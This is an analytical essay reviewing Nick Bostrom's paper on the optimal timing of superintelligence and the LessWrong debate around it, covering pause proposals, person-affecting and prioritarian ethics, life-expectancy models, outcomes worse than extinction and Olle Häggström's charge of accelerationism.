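A pause advocate answered the list point by point in the LessWrong comments, arguing that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but one in 2026 probably wouldn't be. The advocate said most of the other items describe a pause that fails, which doesn't show that going faster would be safer. In the advocate's view, a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no sudden leap. The advocate added that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global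 tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present.

The point about chips and algorithms is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a pause must leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty, for example, would cover both. But governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so the chance of failure counts against attempting one. Stopping research into algorithms also looks much harder than watching large data centres, because a few people with modest computers can do some of that research. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the 14 failures he lists and no matching list of what could go wrong in a race. His list shows that a badly designed pause could be worse than none, but not that a typical one would be.

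Some people who favour a pause would accept a partial one. *We're Not Ready*, from 2023, cautiously supported an American moratorium on training models beyond a certain size, even without international enforcement or limits on hardware and algorithms. Bostrom thinks a similar pause could end in a sudden leap.

The two sides disagree most about the risk of a pause becoming permanent. The advocate on LessWrong said that a global pause should have no fixed length and end only when there is worldwide agreement to lift it, either because AI is safe or because people have decided to take the risk. This makes Bostrom's worry about a permanent pause more plausible, since a few determined governments could prevent such an agreement for decades. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 post about one of his interviews, already quotes him as saying that growing fear of AI could lead to a permanent ban. He thought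 this was unlikely, and still wanted people to be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, replied that overreaction was a real danger but that doing too little was far more likely and would be far more harmful. He also said that MIRI's leaders would regard never building AGI as a catastrophe. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* put the chance of an indefinite halt between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation holds together. Another essay from that year, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gave a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no set end date. Such restrictions might eventually be lifted, so the two estimates are compatible, and both are guesses. But in Bostrom's model even an extra ten years is a large loss, so a ban needn't be permanent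 for the delay to count against it.

### Who would do the pausing?

The danger of a pause also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to *burn its lead*, spending its head start on extra safety work while competitors catch up. This needs no new law or enforcement, and it ends by itself. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and an indefinite ban, especially if it grows out of a popular movement against AI. An international ban with proper inspections would leave fewer places to evade it, but for the same reason it could be the hardest to end.

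When Bostrom wrote the paper, he thought it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead amounted to a few months. In his model, even a few months help a lot. A 50% risk falls to 37% with a three-month pause, 33% with a six-month pause, and 26% with the recommended 1.3 years. A leader that used a lead of three to six months to pause would therefore get more than half of that reduction, but to get the rest it would need competitors to agree to stop as well. He suggests one such agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

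Governments could also allow deployment only once a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but that it would be hard to write sensible standards precisely enough. This approach is the closest real equivalent to the rule in his testing model, so that difficulty matters a great deal.

All of these arrangements take time to prepare, and a plan to pause at the last moment can easily become a reason not to prepare. Tom Davidson, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, wrote in an online discussion that he hesitates to say "pause now" but supports efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world may well need one within two years. He had usually thought of pausing as something in limited supply, to be saved for the right moment. He accepted that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but thought it could also make one less likely.

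One LessWrong commenter called Bostrom's approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", in which you accelerate towards a cliff and pull the handbrake at the last second. The model can show how much this approach depends on the pause. Suppose again that AGI is 20 years away, safety improves by 5% a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. Hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years gives people now alive a 72% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. If the pause never happens, their chance is 50%, which is no better than if they take the full 20 years and launch without a pause, even at the model's inflated death rate. With a death rate of 1% a year, the slow route without a pause gives them a 67% chance. At that level of danger, going fast makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that the pause will happen.

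## Does the case hold if people care about more than their own lifespans?

The models so far treat everyone alive as one average person, who has 40 years left and wants only a long, good life. Real people differ in how soon they will die and how well they live now, and most care about other people too.

### Who gains from an early launch?

Someone who will probably die soon has little time to wait for a safer launch. In the basic example, launching today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year. The best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live, when the risk is still 48%. It is 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left and 12.7 years for someone with 60, by which time the risk has fallen to 13%. A healthy 20-year-old would do better to wait even longer, because the model assumes the same chance of death every year, but real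 20-year-olds rarely die in the next few decades.

People whose lives are bad also have less to lose. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait in the example is 11.3 years for someone whose life would be no better after the launch, but 4.1 years for someone whose life would be ten times as good. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure. The LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) adds that Western politicians tend to be old and so have an extra reason to rush.

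Many policy analysts favour *prioritarian weighting*, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A poor person usually gets more out of the same money, but the weighting applies even when the benefits are equal. In Bostrom's example, a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi might benefit from $100 as much as a poor person would, and a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person. Bostrom concludes that this weighting shortens the optimal wait for superintelligence, because the worse off tend to gain from having it sooner.

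He gives no figures, but the basic model gives a rough estimate. Suppose a quarter of people have ten years left and the rest have 50, which keeps the average at 40. The best wait for the whole group is 7.3 years, with a 23% risk at launch. If years of life count double for those with ten years left, the wait falls to 5.1 years and the risk rises to 29%.

The direction of the shift depends on who counts as worse off. People in poor countries are younger on average but, as Bostrom notes, still have fewer years left than people in rich ones, so giving them extra weight would favor an earlier launch. It is less clear which age group is worse off. If it is the old, because they have few years left, the launch should come sooner, but if it is the young, because they have lived only a few years, it should come later.

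Bostrom rejects the second idea with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He thinks comparing total lifespans is more plausible. In rich countries, he expects people around 80 to do worst on that measure, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This again favours speed, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

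All these weights depend on how people would fare *without* AGI. A prioritarian could instead base them on how people fare in the end. A five-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had one of the shortest lives of anyone, so giving that child extra weight is a reason to wait. The risk-averse version of the model similarly counts the first years of life for more than later ones, and it lengthened the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. So Bostrom's abstract is too confident in stating that prioritarian weighting "further shortens timelines".

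### Is seventy years enough?

Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, which would make the best wait much longer. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that adds little because one has already had a full life. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and they get priority because they can't be sure of reaching 70. On a strict version, a 30-year-old who already expects to reach 70 gains no years that matter from a cure for ageing. If the launch made life twice as good, the highest risk worth taking would be 50%, compared with 98.6% when all 1,400 years count.

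Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. A cure for ageing would remove many of them. He also cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. People making decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live.

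This is good evidence against a cut-off at 70, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value their 500th year. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority, and another that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent. People who would refuse the treatment still bear the full risk of the launch.

### What if only some people get the cure?

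Others may want the treatment and never receive it. The commenter who raised the case of the billionaires listed several reasons, including capture by elites, the exclusion of whole countries and slow distribution. Suppose that 10% of people get 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their ordinary 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. The best wait in the basic example grows only from 9.4 years to 11.5.

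The best wait changes little, but a launch at any level of risk now lowers life expectancy for 90% of people. At a 50% risk, it falls from 40 years to 20. Unless their lives also got much better, they would have no reason to agree to the launch. If they are mostly the world's poor, prioritarian weighting also counts against it. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves such questions outside the paper's scope. That is a serious gap, because his argument that the poor should want superintelligence sooner works only if the benefits reach them.

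### Children, parents and the end of the world

Jan Kulveit objected that counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) misses much of what existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but young people might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He said most people already don't understand how most technology works, but he thought AI could help them understand the world. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside.

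But existing people have that wish themselves, so counting it doesn't require an impersonal view. Hardly anyone has the opposite wish to offset it. An analysis of what is good for existing people can leave it out only by assuming that they care about nothing beyond their own welfare and perhaps that of people they love.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the paper's starting point. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing other people to avoid it. He thought that if you assume humanity should gamble any amount on making the present generation immortal, and that only AI can do this, the answer follows trivially and the modelling is "just fancy dress-up work". He added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died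 out long ago.

The assumptions determine less of the result than Habryka suggests. In Bostrom's models, it is often best to wait for years, and if today's actual death rate continued, the best wait in the basic example would be almost 20 years. Even in the launch-or-never model, a gamble with less than about a 3% chance of success isn't worth taking. But by the same reasoning, an earlier generation could have risked our existence on a 5% chance of success, which is enough to support Habryka's point.

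Another commenter argued that person-affecting views aren't necessarily selfish, since some people who hold them devote much of their lives to helping others. These people think it matters more to help people who exist than to create new happy ones. A different objection is that such views seem to imply we wrong nobody if we create someone with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, though many people think that choice is wrong. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, this has long been considered the most serious objection, but a growing number of philosophers accept the implication, and others have developed versions of the view that avoid it.

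Bostrom's version is also particularly narrow because it counts only people alive today. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a launch in ten years could kill more than a billion people whom his models leave out. Counting these people gives a reason to wait longer, since they benefit from a safer launch and lose nothing from a delay before they are born.

### Is it only an "if"?

Bostrom defended working out what follows from a single ethical view, even one he wouldn't endorse all things considered. His earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, and he asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Habryka said he didn't object to exploring assumptions, but complained that "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" repeatedly gives advice without saying that the advice depends on them.

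The criticism of the wording has some merit. The LessWrong version is a little more careful: it calls the gain in life expectancy "plausible" instead of "clear" and opens with a note that the analysis leaves out other important factors. But both abstracts begin by stating that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, before mentioning any ethical assumption. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration while its defenders retreated to the narrow calculation. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

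Bostrom also argued that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka replied that climate policy looks decades ahead and nuclear waste policy looks centuries ahead. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments still behave more as if they cared only about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current amenities than on climate change or nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring about extinction.

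Another commenter doubted that ordinary people care so strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. More participants did find it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term. This evidence suggests that people care much less about the future than about the present, but Bostrom's models give the future no weight.

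### What would a small sacrifice buy?

A LessWrong reader programmed the basic model to see what would change if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, existing people do best with a launch in 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and delays the launch to 11 years from now. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

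| Launch after | People still alive | Risk at launch | Life expectancy | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 98% | 18.6% | 1,120 years | none |
| 3 years | 93% | 14.6% | 1,110 years | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 88% | 11.8% | 1,090 years | 2.4% |
| 11 years | 76% | 6.3% | 1,010 years | 10% |
| 20 years | 61% | 2.4% | 840 years | 25% |

Waiting does so little harm because the safer launch makes up for much of the loss from ordinary deaths. The two effects are equal at the best date and stay close for a few years afterwards. Lengthening the wait from 8 months to 11 years lowers the average person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 80% to 71%, but raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 81% to 94%. Future generations get the whole benefit of the extra safety and lose nothing from the deaths during the wait.

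The reader found that giving up 10% of life expectancy would delay every launch in Bostrom's first timing table by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. Giving up half would delay every launch by at least 28 years. The reader acknowledged that some of these delays achieve nothing, because the method delays launch for as long as the sacrifice allows, even when safety work is making no progress.

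Giving up a tenth of 1,120 years means losing 112 years, almost three times what the average person has left today, and the loss falls on those who die during the wait. At the model's death rate, if people valued humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the best wait would grow only from 8 months to 11 months. If they valued it at 1,400 years, the best wait would be about 7 years and the risk at launch 9.5%. They would have to value it at about 2,600 years for an 11-year wait to be best.

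If 1% of people die each year, which is closer to reality, the best wait for existing people is already 8.6 years. A 10% sacrifice would extend it to about 28 years and reduce the risk to 1%. Binder, who took the perspective of humanity as a whole, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

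### Outcomes worse than death

*Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* names two main weaknesses in Bostrom's paper, its neglect of how much people care about the survival of the species and of outcomes worse than extinction. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it had raised the possibility of permanent servitude, and thought such outcomes were typical of near misses, for example when AI faithfully serves a few powerful people. Someone replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better than people. Cousin_it answered that powerful people want to feel dominant, whether or not it pays.

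One reader suggested that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death because they count as "arcane", but another pointed out that they happen every day. Medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also prolong their suffering for that long.

In the basic example, the best wait is 9.4 years. It grows to 11.1 years if a fifth of failures lead to servitude instead of extinction, and if that servitude lasts as long as the good life would have and is as bad as the good life is good. If servitude is ten times as bad, the best wait is almost 20 years and the risk at launch is about 6%. Nobody knows the right numbers, but even a modest chance of a bad enough outcome can make the best wait much longer.

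These longer waits rest on the assumption that safety work reduces the risk of servitude as quickly as it reduces the risk of extinction. In cousin_it's scenario the technical work has succeeded, and the danger comes from the people giving the orders. More years of the same research wouldn't reduce that danger, although the delay might give governments time to limit what those people can do.

### Häggström's charge of accelerationism

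The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!* he accuses Bostrom of accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer critics of the recommendations by saying that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one without that restriction, perhaps until it is too late.

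Bostrom's replies on LessWrong are close to the defence that Häggström describes, but he had been publishing the impersonal argument for more than two decades, so he can hardly be hiding it. Häggström also stresses that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the models at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's first timing table, this happens only if safety work makes no progress.

Häggström's objection about preferences is harder to answer. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if you reminded them that they will otherwise die within decades. But if he is right, defenders of the calculation have to claim that people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and doesn't think it can justify risking everyone's life.

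He would require informed consent instead. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. A majority could still impose the risk on billions of people who voted against it, but it would at least have to consider how the benefits would be shared. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper.

### The people who die while the world waits

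Some readers thought the critics were ignoring the harm delay would cause. One LessWrong commenter praised Bostrom for breaking what the commenter called a community taboo by saying that a pause would probably gravely harm billions of living people, including the readers' own parents. The commenter also rejected the idea that vast numbers of possible future people should outweigh everyone alive today, because living people would then count for almost nothing.

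Others replied that many LessWrong readers worry about AI because they fear for themselves and their families. Fast development could also hurt living people without causing extinction, for example through mass unemployment or a concentration of power. One critic argued that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since we blame a factory that causes cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before they would have discovered the cure. The supporter answered that a government that bans the research is more like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

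That is a fair answer about blame, since a ban does actively prevent people from getting something they need. But a launch also affects people without their agreement, and it could kill them. Anyone who counts deaths from a ban as harm must also count deaths from a failed launch, so the answer depends on how large the risk is. The supporter admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Bostrom's conclusion is more striking because, in many of his models, a fairly early launch is best even when the risk is high.
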